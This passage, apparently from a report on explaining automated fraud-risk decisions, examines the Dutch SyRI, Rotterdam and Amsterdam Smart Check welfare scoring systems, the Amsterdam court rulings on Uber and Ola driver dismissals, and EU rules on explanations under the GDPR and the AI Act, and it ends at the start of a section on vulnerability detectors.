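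A language model can also get the direction of a reason wrong. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a similar system for loan applications. They gave a small language model the four main factors behind a score, each with a sign for whether it raised or lowered the risk. In the case they audited, the model described three of the four as raising the risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. One case from a 2.7-billion-parameter model doesn't show how common this error is in larger models. Pratama and Tseng propose checking the finished text to confirm that every factor it names was on the list and that every direction matches, which is sensible for a model of any size.

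Asking a language model to classify the case and give its own reasons is no safer. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared the reasons that language models gave for their decisions on financial tables with SHAP values computed for the same models. For Gemma-2-9B, the reasons and the SHAP values agreed on the direction of a feature's effect 50.0% of the time, and 57.2% when the model also had to give a rationale. The study suggests that the models relied on what a feature's name implies, regardless of the feature's effect in the data.

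*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models in fraud detection and investigation and counted three with evidence from humans or users. One was an experiment in which 750 people saw phishing warnings with explanations, and another compared a model with human reviewers. The third was *FAA Framework* (2025), which describes a language model that investigates card fraud and writes a report on each case. Its developers had no in-house fraud expert, so they used other language models to grade the evidence in the reports.

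## Dutch welfare fraud scoring and the claimants it flagged

The Dutch state and several cities scored people on benefits for fraud risk. Unlike the analysts in the payment experiments, these people usually could not see their scores, and many did not know they had one. A high score could lead to a demand for bank statements, a summons to an interview or a home visit. Court papers, city documents and journalism describe three of these systems in detail. The state kept SyRI secret, Rotterdam stopped using its model and later gave it to journalists, and Amsterdam designed Smart Check to be readable from the start.

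Over six years, Dutch officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants, of defrauding the childcare benefits system, and the government resigned over it in 2021. That figure comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the Dutch newspaper Trouw and the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. A machine learning model helped select the parents, although Lighthouse Reports noted that the extent of its role remains unclear.

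### SyRI and the Hague judgment

SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) linked government files to find people worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Civil rights groups, joined by a trade union federation, sued the state over it. The resulting judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), is the fullest account of how the system worked. Municipalities, the tax authority, the benefit agencies, the immigration service and the labour inspectorate could take part. The law let them link 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to think of personal data that fell outside them. The categories included work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and civic integration duties.

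A SyRI project ran in four steps:

1. A data agency linked the files and replaced names, citizen numbers and addresses with codes.
2. It checked the coded records against a risk model. Each risk indicator that applied to a person earned points, with more points for rarer indicators, and a total above a preset cut-off was a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the hits and passed them to the labour inspectorate, where analysts chose which were worth investigating.
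4. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each person chosen.

The state withheld the indicators, the model and the data used in each project. It gave a few examples of suspicious patterns, such as two claimants who are registered at different addresses but live together, but did not explain what verifiable information these were based on. It had to announce the start of a project in the official gazette, but nobody had to notify the people whose data was used or those who became the subject of a risk report. A report could stay in a register for two years, and people who knew about the register could ask whether they were in it.

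In court, the state argued that SyRI only compared existing records using a "simple decision tree", and that it could not publish the model because people would adjust their behaviour to it. The judges said they could not check the first claim because the state had not given them verifiable information either. They provisionally accepted that SyRI used no self-learning methods, but noted that the law allowed them. A small decision tree is the kind of readable model that Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, but its readability could not help claimants while the state kept the model secret.

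The Hague District Court held that the SyRI law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The court did not object to using data to fight fraud, which it agreed was a pressing problem. It also held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked. The system may not have worked. Privacy First, one of the claimant groups, cites a June 2019 report in the newspaper de Volkskrant that SyRI had not yet detected any fraudsters.

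The reasoning starts from the secrecy of the indicators and the model, which meant that nobody could verify how the decision tree came about or what steps it contained. People with a risk report therefore had no workable way to defend themselves against it, and others could not tell whether the state had processed their data on proper grounds.

The court also saw a risk of discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the system could link people to fraud on the basis of low income or a migration background. The judges did not find that this had happened, but they concluded that nobody could assess whether the safeguards prevented it. The analysts' check in the third step did not resolve this concern, because the state kept their method secret too.

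The judgment does not require every risk model to be public. The court wrote that the law failed without insight into the model, "or at least without further legal safeguards" to compensate. An independent review before each project might have been such a safeguard. Instead, under the SyRI law, each participating body judged for itself whether its data were necessary, and the steering group advising the minister consisted of bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

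The judges struck down the provisions specific to SyRI but left the general power to share data in place. They did not rule on whether SyRI broke data-protection law's limits on automated decisions, which matter more in the case of the dismissed drivers. Privacy First records that the state did not appeal, so the ruling is final.

### Rotterdam's model from the inside

Rotterdam's mayor ended the city's participation in SyRI in 2019 because of doubts about its legal basis. From 2017 to 2021, the city also used its own model, built with the consulting firm Accenture. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking for it. Rotterdam gave them the source code, performance reports and trained model, which no other agency they approached had done. The city refused to release the training data, but then accidentally included it, without names or postcodes, in the code behind charts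 it sent them.

The model used 315 inputs about each of the city's roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. These inputs included age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, language skills, mental health history and caseworkers' own impressions, some of them about appearance. The model consisted of 500 decision trees of up to nine questions each, and each later tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones. The software added up the values from the trees and scaled the sum to a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 people from the top tenth in an average year.

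The journalists tested each input in two ways. For gender, for example, they first compared the scores of the men and women in the data. Women might score higher because they differ from men in other ways, such as age. So the journalists also made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. Any difference between a person's two scores came from gender alone. This second test is a counterfactual explanation applied to a whole population.

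Parents, young people, women, and people with housemates, money problems or addiction problems scored higher. Speaking poor Dutch also raised scores, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination by origin. A struggling mother was one of the highest-risk profiles the journalists built.

These tests show what raised the score, but not how often the model was wrong about each group. The journalists could not measure those error rates because they did not have investigation outcomes for each group. The training data also came from people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of all recipients.

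The scores predicted violations poorly. The city's own evaluation found that the model caught 50% more violations than checking the same number of people at random. If random checks found violations by 10 people out of 100, for example, the model would find 15, and the other 85 would be investigated needlessly. The violations included honest mistakes, because the city had trained the model to predict any breach of the rules.

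### What Rotterdam's claimants could find out

External auditors found that citizens could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a story by WIRED and Lighthouse that the Pulitzer Center republished. An explanation of the score would not have given them much to contest. For one claimant, it might have listed her age, her children, her debts and her weak Dutch. All four could be accurate, leaving her nothing to correct, even though none of them is evidence of fraud. The list would still have been useful because she could have learned from it that the city was counting these things against her.

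*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, a chapter by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that anyone who scrutinised the model's categories could have identified the bias before the city used the model. This is plausible for language, since the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, named fluency in Dutch as an input that could lead to unwanted discrimination in its report *Gekleurde technologie* (2021). But a list of inputs shows only what a model can use. In a model with 500 decision trees, the effect of one trait depends on many others, so the journalists had to run the model to measure it.

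Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after the audit, although the chapter also credits the journalists' report with ending it in 2023. The city told Lighthouse that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. It could have tested for bias sooner, because its code contained a script to check whether people of a certain gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had never used the script.

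After the audit, the city executive accepted all of the audit office's recommendations. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that Rotterdam had started a public register of algorithms with an entry on this model. In a letter to the city council, the trade union FNV and the civil rights group Platform Burgerrechten (2021) asked Rotterdam to stop profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful, and to help claimants with their paperwork instead. The trade publication Gemeente.nu reported that a later audit was considerably milder.

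The research institute TNO examined the fraud algorithm used by Nissewaard, a municipality near Rotterdam. It found that the algorithm gave different results for the same input, as the government told the Tweede Kamer (2021). An explanation of a person's score means little if a second run could produce a different score. Nissewaard stopped using the program.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 with these failures in mind. The system was meant to select new welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers were doing by hand. According to the city's figures, more than half of its investigations of applications found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

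The model was an explainable boosting machine (EBM). In its basic form, an EBM learns a separate curve for each feature, reads off one value per curve and adds them up:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\bigl(\beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})\bigr)$$

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>15</sub> are the applicant's 15 features, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>15</sub> are the curves, β<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Anyone can plot a curve and see, for instance, how the score changes as an applicant's assets grow. The 15 curve values are the terms the model adds up, so they explain the score faithfully without a post-hoc method such as SHAP. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

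The model's features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can be a proxy for ethnicity. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports pointed out two weaknesses in this training data. The labels relied on caseworkers' subjective judgments of whether a case had been worth investigating, and caseworkers had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating, whereas the city's manual process flagged only about 7% of people.

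Amsterdam promised in *Researchworthiness*, its entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that staff could see which data had led to a flag. One employee would check whether the flag was justified, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff would also be trained not to trust the model too much. The entry describes no step for telling applicants that they had been flagged or why.

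The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates that advised the city, did not approve it. The council objected to particular inputs, such as year of birth, and the developers removed those that could discriminate. In March 2022 the council still advised the city to stop the project, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and scoring everyone to find them was disproportionate.

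### The bias that Amsterdam found and corrected

The city tested the first version on about a year of real applications. Staff re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The city calculated error figures for this version at the request of Lighthouse Reports, which published them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
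| Share flagged: of all applicants, how many the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate: of those flagged, how many wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate: of those not worth investigating, how many the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positive share: of all applicants, how many the model flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of the measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. By this measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

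The measures conflict because the same wrong flags enter into all of them:

$$\text{share flagged} \times \text{FDR} = (1-b) \times \text{FPR} = \text{false positive share}$$

FDR is the false discovery rate, FPR the false positive rate, and *b* the share of a group's applications that are worth investigating. The table implies that *b* was 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, if the labels are right. If the city had made the false positive share exactly equal, a non-Dutch applicant whose papers were in order would still have been 1.3 times as likely as a Dutch one to be wrongly flagged, because the same number of wrong flags per 100 applicants would have fallen on 40 such people rather than 53. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps together, but as long as *b* differs and some flags are wrong, the share flagged, the FDR and the FPR cannot all be equal in both groups.

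To correct the bias, the developers reweighted the training data. Among past cases worth investigating, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. This reweighting weakened the link between suspicion and anything correlated with nationality. The gap in the false positive share almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

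The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and the reweighting widened that gap. The city missed this because it had not examined parenthood. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, warned of this kind of problem in a letter, arguing that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain districts, worse off.

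### The pilot and its disputed results

In the spring and summer of 2023, Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations went up instead of down, and flagged cases were hardly more likely to warrant investigation than under the old process. The bias had also reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

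The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, that false positives fell, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. On accuracy, the journalists' account deserves more weight because they published the figures behind it, while the city's summary contains none. Those figures are imperfect, though, because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran the analysis. One would also expect many false positives given the training data, because a cut-off that suits a population in which half the cases are suspicious flags far too many people when few are, although raising the cut-off could have fixed this.

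"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the results on bias. If men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% gap could be distinguished from chance only if the model had wrongly flagged more than 300 of the 1,600 applicants. The old process would have flagged about 110 in total, rightly or wrongly. The reversal could therefore be partly due to chance, but the city could not rule out that it was real.

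Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city council agreed in April 2024 to abandon Smart Check for good.

### What openness did for Amsterdam

The city found the bias because it chose to compare wrong flags between groups. The readable model played only a small part. Nationality was not among its 15 features, so none of its curves could show that it treated non-Dutch applicants differently. The comparison required the true outcomes and the applicants' nationality, and the city could have run it on a model that nobody can read. Journalists could measure which groups scored higher in Rotterdam's model even though its 500 trees were unreadable.

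Smart Check's readability made it easier to argue about the inputs, as the Participation Council did with year of birth. But it could not fix subjective labels or a training set full of suspicious cases, which would affect the accuracy of the scores in any type of model. Smart Check is consistent with Rudin's case for readable models, but it also shows that readability does not guarantee accurate scores.

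Openness probably limited the harm. Rotterdam used its model to select people for about four years, whereas Amsterdam ended its pilot after a few months. The childcare scandal also helped, because it had made evidence of bias politically dangerous by 2023.

Those who built Smart Check thought the city gave up too soon. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, objected that the city went back to caseworkers who are biased too. When Amsterdam measured caseworkers' decisions for comparison, it found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Berkers's objection is serious because nobody can plot curves showing how a caseworker decides, and dropping the model did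 nothing for the people whom caseworkers wrongly flag.

The critics rejected the goal itself. De Zwart granted that Amsterdam had used every tool of responsible AI, but called the result "fundamentally a bad idea". He thought the city had not shown that its need for the algorithm justified the risk of automating unequal treatment. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said its members had always considered the old process discriminatory as well. They wanted the city to deal with the cost of living and the burden of paperwork.

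Giving claimants more rights may not change such views. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of what benefit recipients think of AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly, and most of their opposition remained.

### Dutch practice in 2026

The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use in 2026. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to Amsterdam, said in March 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The Fraud Scorecard, an older points system that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender, ended nationally in 2020. But Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities kept using other software with the same scoring.

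The register describes algorithms to the public but does not always include the tests behind them. Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group that de Zwart once led, filed information requests with ten municipalities to obtain their impact assessments and bias analyses. It also warned that if a city does not update its records when a claimant's savings fall below the limit, an algorithm will keep treating that person as too wealthy for benefits.

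Amsterdam still uses algorithms in welfare, but now to find people who qualify. Since July 2025, one has identified requests for municipal tax relief that meet the conditions, and an employee makes the final decision, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. For a benefit for the self-employed, software compares the applicant's answers with other records and grants about 5% of applications automatically, according to another entry in the register. Staff handle the rest. An applicant whom the software overlooks therefore loses time but does not come under suspicion, and has less need to know why.

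## Drivers dismissed for fraud by Uber and Ola: what the courts ordered disclosed

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits decisions that software makes about people without real human involvement. Uber had closed drivers' accounts for fraud, and Ola, another ride-hailing company, had scored drivers for fraud risk. Drivers for both companies asked the Amsterdam courts to apply the GDPR's limits, which the SyRI judgment had left aside. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom, where the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported them, but Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam.

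### What Uber and Ola told their drivers

Uber's software looked for possible fraud and passed cases to a risk team. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, says that two members of that team then decided unanimously to close the account. Uber sent four drivers messages saying that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's commentary, only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done. Nobody at Uber had spoken to the drivers or heard their side.

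Toby Sterling of Reuters later reported, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers flagged for behaviour such as making unnecessary detours that inflated the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. In both cases, the software inferred the driver's intention from a trip record. A driver who took a longer route because a road was closed could quickly explain that if Uber named the trip, but could not answer an accusation of fraud that gave no details.

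Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile" for its drivers. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (the headline is wrong, since the case was about data) reports that these were used in automated decisions about work and pay. A driver could therefore keep an account and still lose income because of a score. Similarly, Dutch claimants could be investigated without knowing they had a score.

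### When a decision counts as solely automated

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision if:

1. it rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict someone's behaviour, reliability or similar traits), and
2. it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Its preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law may authorise. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

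Losing an account cuts off a driver's income from the app, so the argument was mainly about the word "solely". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the rulings, summarises the relevant guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. Under them, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and the review is more than a token gesture.

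In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its human review. The drivers had not contested that account, as the Dutch legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out. The court ruled against Ola on one point, ordering it to explain the logic of software that deducted money from drivers' earnings, with no human involved, for rides it classed as invalid. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, no Dutch court had recognised a right to such an explanation before.

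The same court had also ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers after Uber failed to appear. *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (ITV News, 2021) reports that Uber said it had not known of the case, while the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had delivered the summons to Uber's headquarters. Because the court heard only the drivers' side, the ruling is poor evidence of how Uber's checks worked.

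The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view of the human review in April 2023. Uber said that one or more people from its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The court held that Uber had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court (2023), a set of London barristers' chambers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

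The company therefore has to prove that its review is real. It could do this with a record of how often reviewers clear drivers the software has flagged. The Feedzai analysts would easily pass such a test because they approved most orders, but they missed more than half of the fraud, so a review can be meaningful in law without being accurate.

On appeal, the court rejected one driver's request, but across its three judgments it treated a wide range of processes as automated decisions. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings, fraud probability scores and account closures.

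Eight months later, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) further widened the concept of an automated decision in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. By that reasoning, a fraud score could count as the decision wherever staff nearly always follow it. But in the SCHUFA case, one company produced the score and another acted on it, so courts might treat a review inside a single company differently.

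### What counts as meaningful information

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers had long disagreed about how much a company must disclose. Metikoš recounts that Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi argued that a company only had to describe in general how its system works, and that the GDPR therefore contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. Their opponents replied that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the grounds for it.

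The Court of Appeal's ruling was closer to the opponents' position. It required the companies to disclose the factors the system considers and their weighting "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. These two requirements are in some tension, because aggregated weights might show a driver that detours count for more than cancelled trips, but not which of last month's trips led to the decision. A feature attribution for the individual case would come closer to explaining it, and drivers can get the trip records under a separate right to a copy of their personal data. They need the records to check the facts, and the system's logic to see why those facts mattered.

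The court limited this right to decisions that are solely automated. Metikoš criticises that limit because the GDPR grants the information "at least in those cases", wording he thinks can include decisions with human involvement. The Austrian data protection authority had granted a request on that broader reading in 2020. Under the court's limit, if a conscientious employee reads a fraud score and dismisses a driver partly because of it, the driver can obtain the underlying data but has no right under this provision to learn how the software produced the score. A company that improves its human review may therefore have to explain less to its drivers.

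### The argument that explanations help fraudsters

According to Fountain Court, Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people get round their checks. The Dutch state had made much the same argument about SyRI. Dutch law lets a company refuse a request for information if this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The Court of Appeal held that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because the companies could protect their secrets and still disclose part of the information.

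The companies' concern is partly reasonable, because someone who learns the exact amount above which a system blocks a payment can stay below it. A thief holding the card would learn as much as the cardholder from the counterfactual that Mestre and colleagues drafted for blocked card payments, which includes a limit of £120.

How much an explanation helps a fraudster depends on what it contains. A dishonest driver learns little from a list of the trips behind an accusation. Exact thresholds are more useful for evasion, although a persistent fraudster can also discover them by trial and error. Some checks, such as whether a driver's login photograph matches the one on file, are hard to fool even for someone who knows about them. A company could therefore disclose the specific conduct it relied on and keep its thresholds secret, which fits the partial disclosure the court had in mind.

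Secrecy also causes harm, because honest drivers cannot correct errors they don't know about and the company keeps making them. The court did not have to weigh that harm against the extra fraud that disclosure might cause, because Uber had not given sufficient grounds for refusing outright.

### What happened after the appeal

In October 2023 the District Court ruled that Uber had failed to comply with the order in the case of two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by an EU agency, puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU, says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business. Uber maintained that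 specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, €824,990,000, over automated suspensions between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had also told drivers too little about automated decisions and has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed.

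In imposing the fine, the authority did not repeat the Court of Appeal's finding. It objected to temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and found automated permanent closures only among drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, describes these decisions as made with no human intervention. Uber told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never closed an account permanently without human review. It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

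A brief suspension can still be serious for someone who relies on the app for a living. It also raises a problem that the earlier litigation did not, because a driver suspended for two days needs an explanation within hours. An explanation that arrives weeks later may still help a driver overturn a permanent closure.

### What the EU's highest court requires

The most authoritative statement of what a company must explain is the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. She asked for the reasons, but the agency's answer hardly explained the refusal. It gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing and said that it had weighted certain data about her equally.

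An Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to CK. According to the expert, this included the data the agency had processed, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have had to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after her own.

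The CJEU took a different approach, confirming that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the automated process works and its result. This rules out the narrow view that Metikoš described. The explanation is meant to let people express a view and contest the decision. The company must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. This duty applies even if the system is complex.

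By that standard, neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not work out from either why they had been refused. The court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had recommended such counterfactual explanations in 2017. These explanations are also the most likely to reveal a threshold to a fraudster, which is seldom a problem in credit scoring because most applicants can't easily change their income or debts.

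The phrase "actually applied" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. An explanation that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the process does not meet it. The court held that the agency would have to explain any mismatch between its equal-weighting account and the assessment the phone company used. The court did not specify how close an approximation has to be, which matters for methods such as LIME, whose explanation of a score can list different factors from SHAP's.

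The general right of access lets CK check whether the data about her are correct. Checking whether the explanation is faithful is harder, since it may require the formula or other people's scores. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that this was incompatible with the GDPR because the interests must be weighed case by case.

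This procedure answers the fraud objection better than a general promise of partial disclosure, because it prevents a company from being the sole judge of its own secrets without automatically revealing them to a fraudster. But it is slow, as CK won a final judgment on her right to an explanation in October 2019 and was still trying to enforce it when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

Banks can draw some practical guidance from the ruling. Mestre and colleagues propose computing SHAP values for every card payment but generating counterfactuals only for blocked payments that a cardholder disputes or an analyst reviews, an estimated 2% to 5% of all blocks. The ruling supports their choice of counterfactuals for customers, and a list of SHAP values would probably fail its plain-language test. However, the researchers rated the methods themselves and did not ask any cardholders whether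 the counterfactuals helped. It is also unclear whether blocking a single payment affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply.

### Fraud detection under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use, and it treats fraud detection inconsistently. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes assessing people's creditworthiness but excludes detecting financial fraud. A bank's card-fraud model is therefore not subject to the high-risk obligations under that heading.

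The exception does not cover all fraud detection. Annex III also lists systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and systems that employers use to monitor workers or end their contracts. The Act's preamble extends the employment entry to people who work through platforms, so a system that flags drivers for dismissal would probably be high-risk. A welfare model like Amsterdam's Smart Check might be too, depending on how closely its flags are tied to the benefit decision.

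For most high-risk uses in the list, Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would cover the gap that Metikoš identified, where an employee dismisses a driver partly because of a fraud score. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, and the Act allows for exceptions.

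Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so people will probably have to wait until then to rely on it.

Platform workers may benefit sooner from a separate law, the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The platform must also explain decisions that an automated system took or supported, and give written reasons for a suspension or closure no later than the day it takes effect. That deadline deals with brief suspensions better than anything in the GDPR. The directive does not apply in the UK, where most of the drivers who sued Uber and Ola worked.

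### When a bank may not explain

By contrast, EU anti-money-laundering law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported the customer's transactions to the authorities, or that it is or may be analysing them for laundering. This is called "tipping off". A customer who knew about the report could move the money or destroy evidence before investigators acted.

The conflict with the right to an explanation is smaller for card fraud, where the cardholder is usually the victim and the bank has good reason to talk to them. It is greatest for suspected money mules. A European bank could have a language model write out its reasons for suspecting a customer, as OCBC does, but it could not send the customer that text if it revealed a report or an investigation.

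The GDPR allows laws to restrict the right of access where that is necessary and proportionate. A new EU regulation on money laundering, which applies from 10 July 2027, sets more specific rules. A bank may use AI when deciding whether to refuse or drop a customer, but a person must meaningfully review the decision, and the customer may obtain an explanation and challenge it. The right to an explanation does not cover reports of suspicious transactions.

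That line is hard to follow if the suspicion is the main reason for closing the account. A truthful explanation would reveal the suspicion, and a vague one would give the customer too little to contest. Even silence can be a clue if the bank normally explains its decisions. If an authority or court could examine the withheld reasons, as the CJEU requires for trade secrets, someone other than the bank could at least check them without alerting the customer.

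## Vulnerability detectors that flag the right function for the wrong lines

A developer who gets a warning about a security flaw can read the suspect code, so they are better placed than the claimants and drivers in the earlier cases. But a function can run to hundreds of lines, and most detectors researchers have built flag only the whole function. Attribution methods can show which lines contributed most to the flag, but in several studies those lines had little to do with the flaw, even when the function did contain one.

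### How a detector learns to flag functions

To train these detectors, researchers search the history of open-source projects for changes that fixed a security flaw. They label the old version of every function that the fix changed as vulnerable, and other functions as harmless. Software splits each function into tokens, such as names, brackets and operators, and training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Given a new function, the model outputs a probability that it is vulnerable. The training includes no information about where the flaw was or why the code was unsafe.

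*Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers on machine learning detectors from leading conferences and journals, and found that 88% defined the task as labelling single functions. One example it gives is a function in TensorFlow Lite, a machine learning library, which divides the size of an input by a number of parts. The program crashes if that number is zero, but if every caller rules out zero, there is nothing to repair. To repair the function, a developer needs to know that the division is the problem and that a zero can reach it, and a flag on the whole function provides neither piece of information.

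Researchers know about this gap. The 2024 survey *Direction for Detection* describes explanations as the link between a verdict and its possible causes. *AI-Based Software Vulnerability Detection* (Shimmi, Okhravi and Rahimi, 2025) reviewed 98 papers from 2018 to 2023 and named interpretability and dataset quality among the main limitations.

### Detection Alignment

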